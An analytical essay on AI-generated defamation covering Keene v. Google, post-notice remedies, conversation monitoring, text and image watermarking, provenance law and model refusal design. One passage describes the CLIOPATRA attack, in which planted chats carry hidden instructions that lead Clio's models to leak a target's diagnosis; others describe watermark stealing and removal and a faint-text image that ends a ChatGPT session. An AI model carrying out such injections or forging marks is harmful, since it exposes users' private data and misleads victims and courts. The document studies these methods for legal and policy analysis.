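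*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, concerns what happens after a company is notified of a false output. James Keene is an author and television producer whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. While in prison for a drug offense, he befriended a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, for the FBI. Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google's AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Hall, not Keene, is serving a life sentence, so the software seems to have confused the two men.

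Keene says he complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, and again after June 27. He alleges that Google apologized privately and blamed an "unknown error" by its AI. But on June 15, 2026, more than a year after he first complained, an AI Overview allegedly stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Other AI Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" that July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on September 27. These dates come from the amended complaint he filed in court on October 14, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published the article.

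Google asked the court to dismiss the original complaint, arguing in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because disclaimers accompany them, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. Bot Mutiny reports that he considered it disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, and that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject. Keene therefore has to prove actual malice. The ruling did not decide whether Google had acted with malice or failed in any duty.

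The output of June 15, 2026 is probably Keene's best evidence, because it repeated the false claim of a life sentence that he had complained about. The later outputs are harder to connect to his complaints. Telling Google that Keene is not a murderer doesn't tell it that he never sold guns. And because he has a drug conviction, a court may see "kingpin" as an exaggeration rather than a new falsehood.

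Repeating a false statement after being told about it does not by itself prove actual malice. Volokh, discussing Starbuck's similar allegation in Reason (2025), suggested that a company might act with actual malice if it kept publishing statements after its executives and lawyers knew they were false. Google could reply that it believed it had fixed the error. Keene will need evidence of what Google did between its apology and the following June, and whether anyone tested the result.

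A duty to act after notice also needs a rule for what counts as notice. It seems fair to ask a victim for the false words, the product that displayed them, the date and some evidence that they are false. These details would also help a court judge Starbuck's letters to Google in 2025. It would be unfair to ask the victim for every possible rewording of the claim. If a company learns that a man is not serving a life sentence, it should be expected to stop its model from saying that he is, even if the model names a different prison.

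### What a company can do about a known falsehood

The available measures differ in whether they affect new answers or copies that people have already shared.

| Measure | Effect on new answers | Effect on copies already shared |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output | Stops it wherever the filter runs | None |
| Correct the model or the sources it uses | Makes the error rarer, ideally in every wording | None |
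| Tell earlier recipients | None | Some may delete or correct their posts |
| Ask platforms to remove copies | None | Removes those that someone finds and the platform agrees to delete |

Blocking a name is the quickest remedy, but it is crude. By late 2024, ChatGPT was cutting off any answer that would have included the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had earlier falsely accused of bribery. Such a filter also blocks true answers about the mayor and answers about anyone else named Brian Hood. It works only where the company installs it, as Starbuck found when Meta's voice feature repeated claims that its text chatbot had stopped making.

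Correcting the model is a better long-term remedy. In an AI search summary, the company may only have to stop the software from combining pages about two different people. If the error comes from the model's training, developers may have to train it further and then test many phrasings of the question to check whether the error is gone. Neither correction changes copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

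If the deployer keeps records, it can send a correction to the users who received the false answer, and nobody else can identify them all. Users who shared the answer may then delete their posts, including ones the victim has never seen. But to find the recipients, the company has to search their conversations for the victim's name, and the correction could remind people of an accusation they had ignored. The company also can't easily contact people who used a search engine without signing in.

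Asking platforms for removal is the only measure in the table that targets the copies directly. In the United States, a platform can usually refuse because of Section 230. A company that owns the platform, as Meta owns Facebook and Google owns YouTube, can remove the copies itself, but screenshots remain on people's phones and in private chats.

Speed matters more because shared copies are so hard to recover. Suppose a chatbot gives the same falsehood to 50 people a day and one in 500 of them posts it, the invented rate used earlier. On average, a new public copy appears every ten days. If the company blocks the answer two days after a complaint, there will probably be no new copies in that time, but if it takes 400 days, there will be about 40.

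### Privacy, cost and false alarms

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets, so any system that reads their conversations can itself cause harm. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how to extract such secrets from Clio's summaries. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker submits fake chats that resemble the victim's and contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to reveal the details. If Clio discards groups with fewer than 50 chats, the attacker submits 49, so the group survives only if the victim's chat joins it. The attacker then looks for the diagnosis in the published summary.

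The attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of the target chats, and when it produced an answer, it was almost always right. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on their own copy of Clio, using a set of real chats with invented medical ones mixed in. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the set was large. Outside testers Anthropic brought in for a 2026 pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests did not cover an attacker who plants chats and then reads the published results.

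This is mainly an argument against publishing detailed summaries. A company that uses them only for safety can keep them internal, but its safety staff can then link conversations to people, which intrudes on users more directly. Searching stored answers for a name after a complaint seems easier to justify than reading everyone's chats in case something turns up, because the search has a defined purpose and can stop when the company finds the error.

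Software can read conversations cheaply. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Most of the expense comes from having people check what the software flags. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million answers about named people are defamatory. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about 11 of every 12 flags would be wrong. At ten minutes each, staff would need 1,815 hours to review them. If the company instead blocked every flagged answer without review, it would suppress thousands of true statements, some of them about real crimes. A complaint from the victim avoids most of this work because it narrows the search to answers about one person.

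### Whether looking creates liability

Companies may also worry that whatever they find will be used against them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of a user's post partly because the service moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to remove that penalty for moderating. But Section 230 may not cover a company's own AI answers, and *Bouck* suggests that courts could treat automated screening as a source of the company's knowledge.

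A company that chooses not to monitor still risks liability. If it skipped an inexpensive and effective check, it may well have been negligent, which is enough for private plaintiffs like Wolf River. Failing to investigate is not by itself actual malice, but the Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that purposely avoiding the truth can be. A company would therefore take a considerable risk if it ignored its complaints inbox to avoid learning what was in it.

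The worry is more reasonable for flags that nobody has reviewed. A company with 10,890 of them has a written list of possible falsehoods. A plaintiff's lawyer could demand the list and present it as proof that the company knew the statements were false, although most of them are true. Courts could avoid punishing the company for making the list by treating an unreviewed flag as a reason to check a statement, not as knowledge that it is false. Under a similar rule in the Digital Services Act, platforms don't lose their protection from liability merely because they voluntarily look for illegal content, but they can lose it if they find some and leave it up.

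## What watermarks and provenance records can prove

A company that receives a complaint may answer that its model never wrote the statement. It may be right, because anyone can edit a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of a chatbot conversation that never happened.

Suppose the dentist falsely accused of stealing drugs finds the accusation in a post, and the poster says a chatbot wrote it. To hold the AI company responsible, she would want to show which model produced the text, when and for whom, whether anybody altered it afterwards, and who spread it. The date may show whether the company had already received her complaint. The prompt matters because the person who wrote it may have supplied the accusation.

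She might look for a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the words or pixels, or a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file. She could also ask for the company's logs of prompts and answers.

| What she must show | Text watermark | Image watermark | Provenance record | Company's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model made it | Usually only the company, and only for longer passages | Usually only the company | The company and often the tool, if the record is still attached | Yes, if the company kept the conversation |
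| When | No | Usually not | Often | Yes |
| For whom | No | Usually not | Usually not | The account, though not always the person |
| Whether anyone altered it | No | No | Shows that the file changed after signing | Yes, by comparison with the original |
| Who spread it | No | No | No | No, apart from visits to a public link |

Evidence about who spread the accusation has to come from the posts themselves and from the platforms' account records.

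### How a text watermark works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed adjusting those scores in a pattern that software can reconstruct later. The method repeats four steps for each new token:

1. The software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
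2. It uses the number to split the vocabulary into a favored half and an unfavored half.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every favored token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

The favored half changes with every token, so readers won't notice the model overusing particular words. The bonus has little effect where only one word makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack."

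To test a passage, somebody who knows the secret settings rebuilds the split for each token and counts the favored ones. People who write without knowing the split will land on favored tokens about half the time. The detector then calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of favored tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the favored share of the vocabulary, which is 0.5 in this example. The bottom half of the formula is the standard deviation, or the typical amount by which the count varies through luck. Treating each word as one token gives these results:

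| Words | Favored words | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | z | Chance of at least this many in human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 7.07 | 4.24 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| 25 | 16 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | About 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.58 | 3.16 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The 200-word passage and the 25-word quotation have almost the same share of favored words, 65% and 64%. The longer passage is strong evidence of a watermark, while the quotation is almost worthless as evidence, because a share that high is much less likely to occur by chance over 200 words than over 25. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a passage as marked only if z is above 4, which would require 23 favored words in a 25-word quotation. The harmful part of an answer is often only about ten words long, like "The dentist lost her license in 2019 for stealing drugs." That sentence could not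 reach the threshold even if every word were favored.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested longer passages of 200 tokens, generated with a small model, and detected the watermark in 98.4% of them at this threshold. Most of the passages they missed gave the model little choice of words, typically because it was repeating text it had memorized.

At the same threshold, the expected rate of false matches is 3 in 100,000, so a platform that scanned ten million posts written entirely by people would wrongly flag about 300. The true number would probably be higher, since *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this z-test flags more unmarked text than the theory predicts. Unless the detector ignores repetitions, repeated phrases can also cause false matches, because a phrase that happens to end in a favored word adds to the count each time it appears.

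With a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human text, the detector would produce 100,000 false matches on the platform. If the platform also carried 1,000 marked posts and the detector found 800 of them, fewer than one match in a hundred would be correct. False matches are much less of a problem for the dentist, who is testing one post that she already has reason to link to a chatbot.

### How SynthID differs

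SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes how the software draws a word from the model's scores without changing the scores themselves. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains the procedure. The software draws several candidates at random, using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random.

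Suppose the model is finishing the sentence "The clinic has a … reputation" and the software draws "strong," "good," "good" and "solid." In the first round, "strong" (score 1) beats one "good" (score 0), and "solid" (score 1) beats the other. The second round uses a different key, which scores "strong" 0 and "solid" 1, so the model writes "solid." A detector with the keys averages the scores of all the words in a passage. The average should be about one half in human text and higher in watermarked text.

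The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues raises the probability of favored words above what the model assigned. SynthID leaves each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so the mark should not change the quality of the writing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google tested this by giving some Gemini users marked answers and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude.

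SynthID still needs a long passage in which the model could choose between different words. Anthropic warns that its watermark is sparser in factual text, where often only one word is correct. This is a serious limit in defamation cases, because the model has few alternatives when it writes names, dates and criminal charges.

Claimants also can't test for a watermark without the company's key. Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark from outside by asking the model thousands of times to finish sentences with one of four words. Certain shifts in its word choices depending on the preceding text would suggest a watermark. A published version of this test found no watermark in ten initial attempts on a Claude model that Anthropic describes as marked.

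A redesigned test found a strong pattern in Claude Fable 5.1. But the model refused 44% of the requests, with refusals concentrated on certain prompts, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The case for a watermark strengthened when Anthropic started marking Claude Sonnet 5 and a very similar pattern appeared there. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as marked, showed no such pattern. Desyatirikov concludes that only Anthropic's detector could show whether the answers carry a mark.

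Few people can use such a detector. Anthropic offers its own to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and certain other organizations, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. The dentist would have to persuade someone with access to run the test, or get a court to order it. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who formerly worked at OpenAI and proposed an early text watermark in 2022, said he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

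### Edited text and forged marks

Ordinary editing can quickly weaken a text watermark. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whether a word is favored depends on the word before it. If someone replaced 50 of the 200 words in the earlier example at random, only about 56% of the original pairs of adjacent words would remain (75% of 75%). The surplus of favored words would then fall from 30 to about 17, and z from 4.24 to about 2.4. In a method that uses the four preceding words, only about 24% of the original five-word sequences would remain.

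OpenAI found a similarly sharp drop in detection when it tested its own watermark, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology topics, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and about 95% of passages of 400 tokens. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the model has less choice. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. Rewording or translating a passage mostly destroys the signal.

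Watermarks survive editing better in long documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if an editor who knew the settings changed 200 words of a strictly watermarked 1,000-word passage, the z-score would still be about 6.3. But people who share a chatbot's answer about a dentist will usually share only a few sentences.

Forged watermarks could also make a company look responsible for something a person wrote. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev showed that an attacker could learn to imitate or remove several kinds of watermark by studying a model's answers. Their attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. These results may not apply to the watermarks companies use today, but they are a reason not to treat a detected watermark as conclusive.

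A lie invented by a person can carry a genuine watermark. A rival could write the false story about the dentist in Spanish and ask Claude to translate it. Anthropic states that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The detector would correctly find that Claude was involved, although the rival invented the accusation.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that companies could end up with marked documents if they ask Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the detector to find the mark, but heavier editing will leave enough. Anthropic accepts that the mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. That distinction could decide a defamation case, since Anthropic's responsibility depends on whether Claude added the falsehood.

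### Image watermarks and signed records

An image has millions of pixels, so a watermark can consist of many changes that are too small for people to notice. For systems like SynthID's image version, developers generally train two neural networks together, one to make slight changes across the picture and the other to detect them. During training, the developers crop, compress and resize the marked pictures before detection, so that the networks learn a pattern that such edits don't easily destroy.

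OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks to its images since May 2026 and to supported audio since July. It also attaches provenance records that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a C2PA record contains more information, while the watermark is more likely to remain after a screenshot.

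A C2PA record lists facts about a file, such as the tool that made it, the date and any recorded edits. The software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, adds it to the record and signs the record with the company's private key. Anyone can use a public certificate to confirm who signed the record, and recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed. Editing programs that support the standard can add a new signed entry that refers to the old one. For the dentist, a complete record would be better evidence than a watermark, because it could date the file and reveal later changes.

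The record is also much easier to lose. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's metadata, and OpenAI notes that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can also remove or break the record. The Vermont dealer who posted Meta AI's answer about Starbuck would have removed any record by taking a screenshot, even without meaning to. A text watermark would have remained in the words, which somebody could have copied out of the picture and tested, although that answer might have been too short to test reliably.

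Image watermarks can also fail. OpenAI warns that compression, cropping and noise can degrade them. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo described UnMarker, a general attack that cut detection of the more robust watermarks they tested to 43% at best. If OpenAI's public checker finds no signal in a file, the company draws no conclusion about whether its tools made the file.

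A valid signature proves who signed a record, but not that the content is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken.

### How often platforms label marked content

Most people will never run a detector, so a mark can warn them only if the platform reads it and displays a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video that carried a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see the notice. The same month, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that in a larger test, five platforms correctly labeled only about 30% of 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos.

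Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms have changed their systems since. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes uneven progress. TikTok has been working with the C2PA coalition and expanding its automatic labels, while a Facebook executive said the company's ranking software treats low-quality AI content the same as content made by people.

Even perfect labeling would do little for most victims of chatbot errors, because a label identifying text as AI-generated does not indicate whether the text is true. People who read the false story about the dentist may already know that a chatbot wrote it, and some will trust it more for that reason.

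### The company's own logs

If the company still has the conversation, the dentist could use its logs to answer almost everything on her list. The logs would include the prompt, the exact answer, the time and the account. Her lawyer could compare the answer with the post and discover, for example, that the sharer had cut the words "a different dentist." The lawyer could also see from the prompt whether a rival had written the accusation himself and asked for a translation.

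Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their watermarks do not identify the user. Researchers have designed watermarks that could, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes one. But such a watermark would make everything people wrote with a chatbot traceable to them, including anonymous criticism of an employer or a government. ElevenLabs needed records connecting the Biden robocall recording to a customer before it could suspend that customer's account.

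Companies control their logs, so a claimant who wants to use them as evidence normally has to sue to get them, and by then they may be gone. OpenAI, for instance, normally erases ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered the chats of people with no connection to the dispute, and OpenAI objected that it violated their privacy.

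A dentist who finds a false answer should send the company the exact text and ask it in writing to preserve the conversation. This narrow request protects other users better than an order to keep every conversation, but it won't help if the prompter used a downloaded model.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to require marks and labels. Abbas and colleagues list rules on provenance among the approaches on which lawmakers have increasingly concentrated since 2023. The main dates in the EU, California and China are:

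| Date | Place | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China | AI services must label their output, and platforms must check for labels |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | New generative AI systems must mark their output |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Large AI providers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | The marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August 2 |
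| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms must look for provenance data and show it to users |
| February 2, 2027 | EU | Companies that signed the code of practice must make their detectors work together |
| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer provenance records |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output identifiable by machine, as far as technically feasible. The requirement covers text, images, video and audio, but exempts tools that only help with standard editing. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

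The details are in two documents that are not legally binding. The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on July 20, but they apply only once it formally adopts them in every EU language. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as non-binding but meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The other document is a voluntary code of practice, which had around 190 signatories by August, including Anthropic. Checking a file for watermarks currently means trying each company's detector in turn, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. By February 2027, the signatories must have a shared way to direct people to the right detector.

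Article 50 also requires some people who use AI professionally to disclose it. For text, this duty generally applies only to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Stan (2026) observed in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may carry a hidden mark. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes, so a father who posts a chatbot's answer about a dentist in a parents' group has no duty to label it.

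California's AI Transparency Act covers providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in their systems' output that gives the provider, the system and its version, the date, and a unique identifier. These details cover much of what a claimant needs to show. Providers must also give the public a free detection tool. But the act doesn't cover text, so it would not help the dentist. From January 2027, it will also forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from uploaded files, as far as technically feasible.

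China's rules go furthest in assigning duties to AI services, platforms and users alike. AI services must add visible labels to text, images, audio and video that could mislead the public, and put hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must read the metadata and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label. A service can give a user an unlabeled copy on request, but it must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months, which could make it possible to identify a sharer even without the label.

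### Whether a missing mark should count against the company

A missing watermark could be evidence that the company's model did not write the text, or it could be a failure for which a court should blame the company.

How much it proves about origin depends mostly on length and editing. Suppose that, before any test, ChatGPT and a human author are equally likely to have written a passage, and that ChatGPT was marking its text at the time. OpenAI's detection rates, with its target of 1% false positives, would change the odds as follows:

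| Passage | Chance that ChatGPT wrote it if the detector finds a mark | Chance if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 99% | 17% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 99% | 5% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |

A missing mark is good evidence against a claim that a 300-word screenshot is an exact copy of ChatGPT's answer, but it has almost no value as evidence if somebody has edited the passage. The table probably overstates the detector's accuracy in defamation cases, because the rates for unedited text come from psychology passages, which give a model more freedom than a list of criminal charges.

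Claimants can reasonably argue that a company is at fault if it does not mark its output. The company knows that people will copy its answers without their context, and it has chosen not to use an inexpensive way of identifying them. If nobody can then prove where an accusation came from, the victim suffers for the company's choice. American courts sometimes treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, and victims might ask them to treat breaches of marking laws the same way.

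An invisible watermark would not have stopped anyone from believing the story about the dentist, so leaving it out did not cause her lost patients. At most, it made her case harder to prove. OpenAI developed a text watermark years before introducing one, and delayed it partly over concern about the effect on non-native English speakers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. It still does not mark text by default outside the EU, and California's act does not require it to. Blaming OpenAI for an unmarked answer given to a user in Ohio would punish it for breaking a rule that does not exist there.

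It seems fairer to let a missing mark affect only the proof of origin, and only when the law required the company to add one. If other evidence, such as the prompter's testimony, connects the answer to the company's model, a court could then require the company to search its logs before denying that its model wrote the text. If the company refused, the court could infer that the model did write it. The dentist would still have to prove the rest of her claim.

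### Whether marking increases a company's exposure

A watermark would make it harder for a company to deny that a passage came from its model, and companies might worry that this will make them easier to sue. But origin has seldom been the main dispute in lawsuits over chatbots' false statements. In *Walters* and *Starbuck v. Google*, the companies argued mostly about publication, warnings and fault. Anthropic states that its watermark does not change who is legally responsible for a text, and the mark does not prove carelessness or actual malice.

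A watermark adds most to a company's exposure when a copy has lost its context, as when an anonymous account posts three paragraphs about a dentist without saying that a chatbot wrote them. Without the watermark, the dentist might never discover that an AI company was involved. The added exposure is hardly unfair, since the company would have to answer only for harm its model may have contributed to.

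The more serious risk to companies is that a jury will think a watermark match proves more than it does. In the translated story, Claude's mark would be present throughout, and if Anthropic had deleted the conversation, it would struggle to prove that the user had supplied the accusation. A company that feared this would have a reason to keep everyone's chats longer, which would be bad for privacy. Courts can reduce that pressure by requiring claimants to show that the model added the accusation, not just that it processed the passage.

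Watermarks can also protect companies. If someone invents a long conversation with ChatGPT and posts a screenshot, the company can point to the missing watermark if it reliably marks its text. Without watermarking, it would have to rely on a search of its logs.

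## How far expected sharing should change what models produce

Watermarks and logs help people trace a falsehood after it has spread. Developers can also change their models to produce fewer falsehoods, or to word answers so that copies do less damage. Any such change also affects the many users who never share anything, and stronger changes deprive them of more true and useful answers.

### Five changes, from mildest to strongest

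Suppose again that someone asks a chatbot about the dentist who never lost her license. A developer could build the chatbot to answer in any of these ways:

| Change | What the user might read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt stated inside the sentence | "She may have lost her license, but I could be confusing her with someone else" | The accusation still spreads |
| Sources attached to claims | "The state licensing board lists her license as active," with a link | Slower answers, and sources can be wrong |
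| Declining to guess | "I have no reliable information about her disciplinary record" | Loses guesses that would have been right |
| Refusing the topic | "I can't discuss allegations against individuals" | Loses well-documented facts |
| Blocking the name | An error message | Loses everything about everyone with that name |

A screenshot can leave out a warning beside the answer, and people who see a repost are unlikely to have read the company's terms. An older version of Anthropic's terms, for example, makes customers responsible for evaluating outputs "before using or sharing" them. Doubt expressed within a sentence is harder to remove because the sharer has to rewrite the text. To train a model to express doubt accurately, developers can ask it questions with known answers, compare how confident its wording is with how often it is right, and reward wording that matches. But an accusation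 can be defamatory even when the speaker expresses doubt, and readers would soon ignore "may" if it appeared in every sentence.

Developers attach sources by connecting the model to a search engine and training it to link each claim to a page the search returned. Links alone are not enough, since Google's summary about Wolf River cited four sources and none of them reported the lawsuit. A better system would use a second program to compare each claim with the linked page, which the Munich judges thought Google could do, and delete claims the page doesn't support. This would probably have removed the claim about the Wolf River lawsuit. To avoid blaming one dentist for another's disciplinary order, the program would also need an identity check like the one that might have spared MacIsaac.

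Getting a model to decline is harder, because ordinary training encourages it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, proves that the statistical goal of a model's first stage of training leads to errors even if all the training data is true. The proof relies on writing only valid statements being at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model could still avoid errors by always answering "I don't know".

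Later training can reduce guessing, but the usual tests have discouraged developers from doing this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, pointed out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies training them, a reason to attempt every question. Suppose a developer instead awards one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and deducts *k* points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns more on average than declining only when

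p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 19 raises that threshold to 95%. A developer could set a low penalty for film trivia and a high one for accusations against named people. Expected sharing would be one reason to raise the penalty, because it increases the average harm of a wrong answer.

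Refusing whole topics is simpler. Developers train the model on examples of requests to decline, or use a classifier to stop those requests before the model answers. OpenAI moved away from this approach in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completion, in which trainers score the answer rather than the request. Answers that break the safety rules lose points, with more lost for serious breaches, and answers within the rules earn more points the more helpful they are. A model trained this way could explain how licensing boards discipline dentists without accusing a particular dentist. But OpenAI designed the method mainly for requests that could be harmless or dangerous, such as questions about igniting fireworks. It does less to prevent an accusation that nobody scoring the answer recognizes as false.

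Developers can block a name without training the model. The filter that cut off ChatGPT's answers about Brian Hood in 2024 also covered several other people, including Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. According to an Ars Technica report collected by the AI Incident Database, the filter ended the chat whenever one of these names came up, whatever the context. It did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products, so those products could still repeat the falsehoods. Strangers could also use the filter to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, showed that a blocked name in faint lettering on an image could end a user's session.

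### What developers have written about harm through other people

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists among its risks damaging errors about a person "that may get amplified through social media." It classes them as "execution errors," along with wrong medication doses. It proposes milder remedies for these errors, such as avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. It discusses refusal under a separate heading, for harmful instructions.

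A year later OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them, minimizing harm, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Sharing is clearly a foreseeable consequence of some answers. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds that OpenAI also replaced its separate risk categories for execution errors and misaligned goals with one for failures that originate with the model, though he would have kept them separate.

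KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that, under the new edition of the Model Spec, what suits a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The rule concerns private information, but the same reasoning applies to accusations. A model usually can't predict whether someone will share an ordinary answer, but when a user asks for a public post, a review or a press release, sharing is the purpose of the request.

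Anthropic relies less on rules. Its constitution for Claude contains some absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints," according to Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust*, but much of the text explains the company's reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training. Under the constitution, Claude should hold what it does without instructions to a higher standard than what a user has asked for, and take more care over harm it causes directly than over harm that comes about through someone else's free choice.

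This guidance calls for extra care with an invented criminal conviction because nobody asked for it, but for less care because much of the harm may depend on a person's choice to share it. The case for extra care seems stronger when the sharer believes the answer, as the father who warned other parents about the dentist did.

These documents describe the companies' aims, which their models do not always meet. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

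The companies' safety frameworks deal with the most severe risks, so they are less relevant to chatbots' mistakes. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability in 2023, but dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to the Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could be used to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior and cause severe harm on a large scale. A false story about one dentist would fall far below that threshold, and readers who trust the chatbot could believe it without any unusual persuasion.

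### How often models guess

Tests in the fall of 2026 found large differences in how often leading models guess. Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The first two models were running at maximum effort.

The rate does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were false. Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions a model answered correctly and divides the wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The rate therefore measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one. Two invented models, each given 100 questions, show how misleading it can be as a count of falsehoods:

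| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 24 | 36 | 40% |

Model A has the higher rate but makes only a quarter as many false statements. Anyone choosing between them would also need to know their accuracy.

The rate is an even poorer measure of defamation. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, says that its questions are deliberately difficult and that models must answer them without tools or supporting documents. A wrong answer about chemistry or tax law usually doesn't damage anyone's reputation. Many errors that led to lawsuits also came from products that search the web, as when Google's software combined Ashley MacIsaac's biography with another man's. A model could decline nearly every question it can't answer from memory and still make that mistake.

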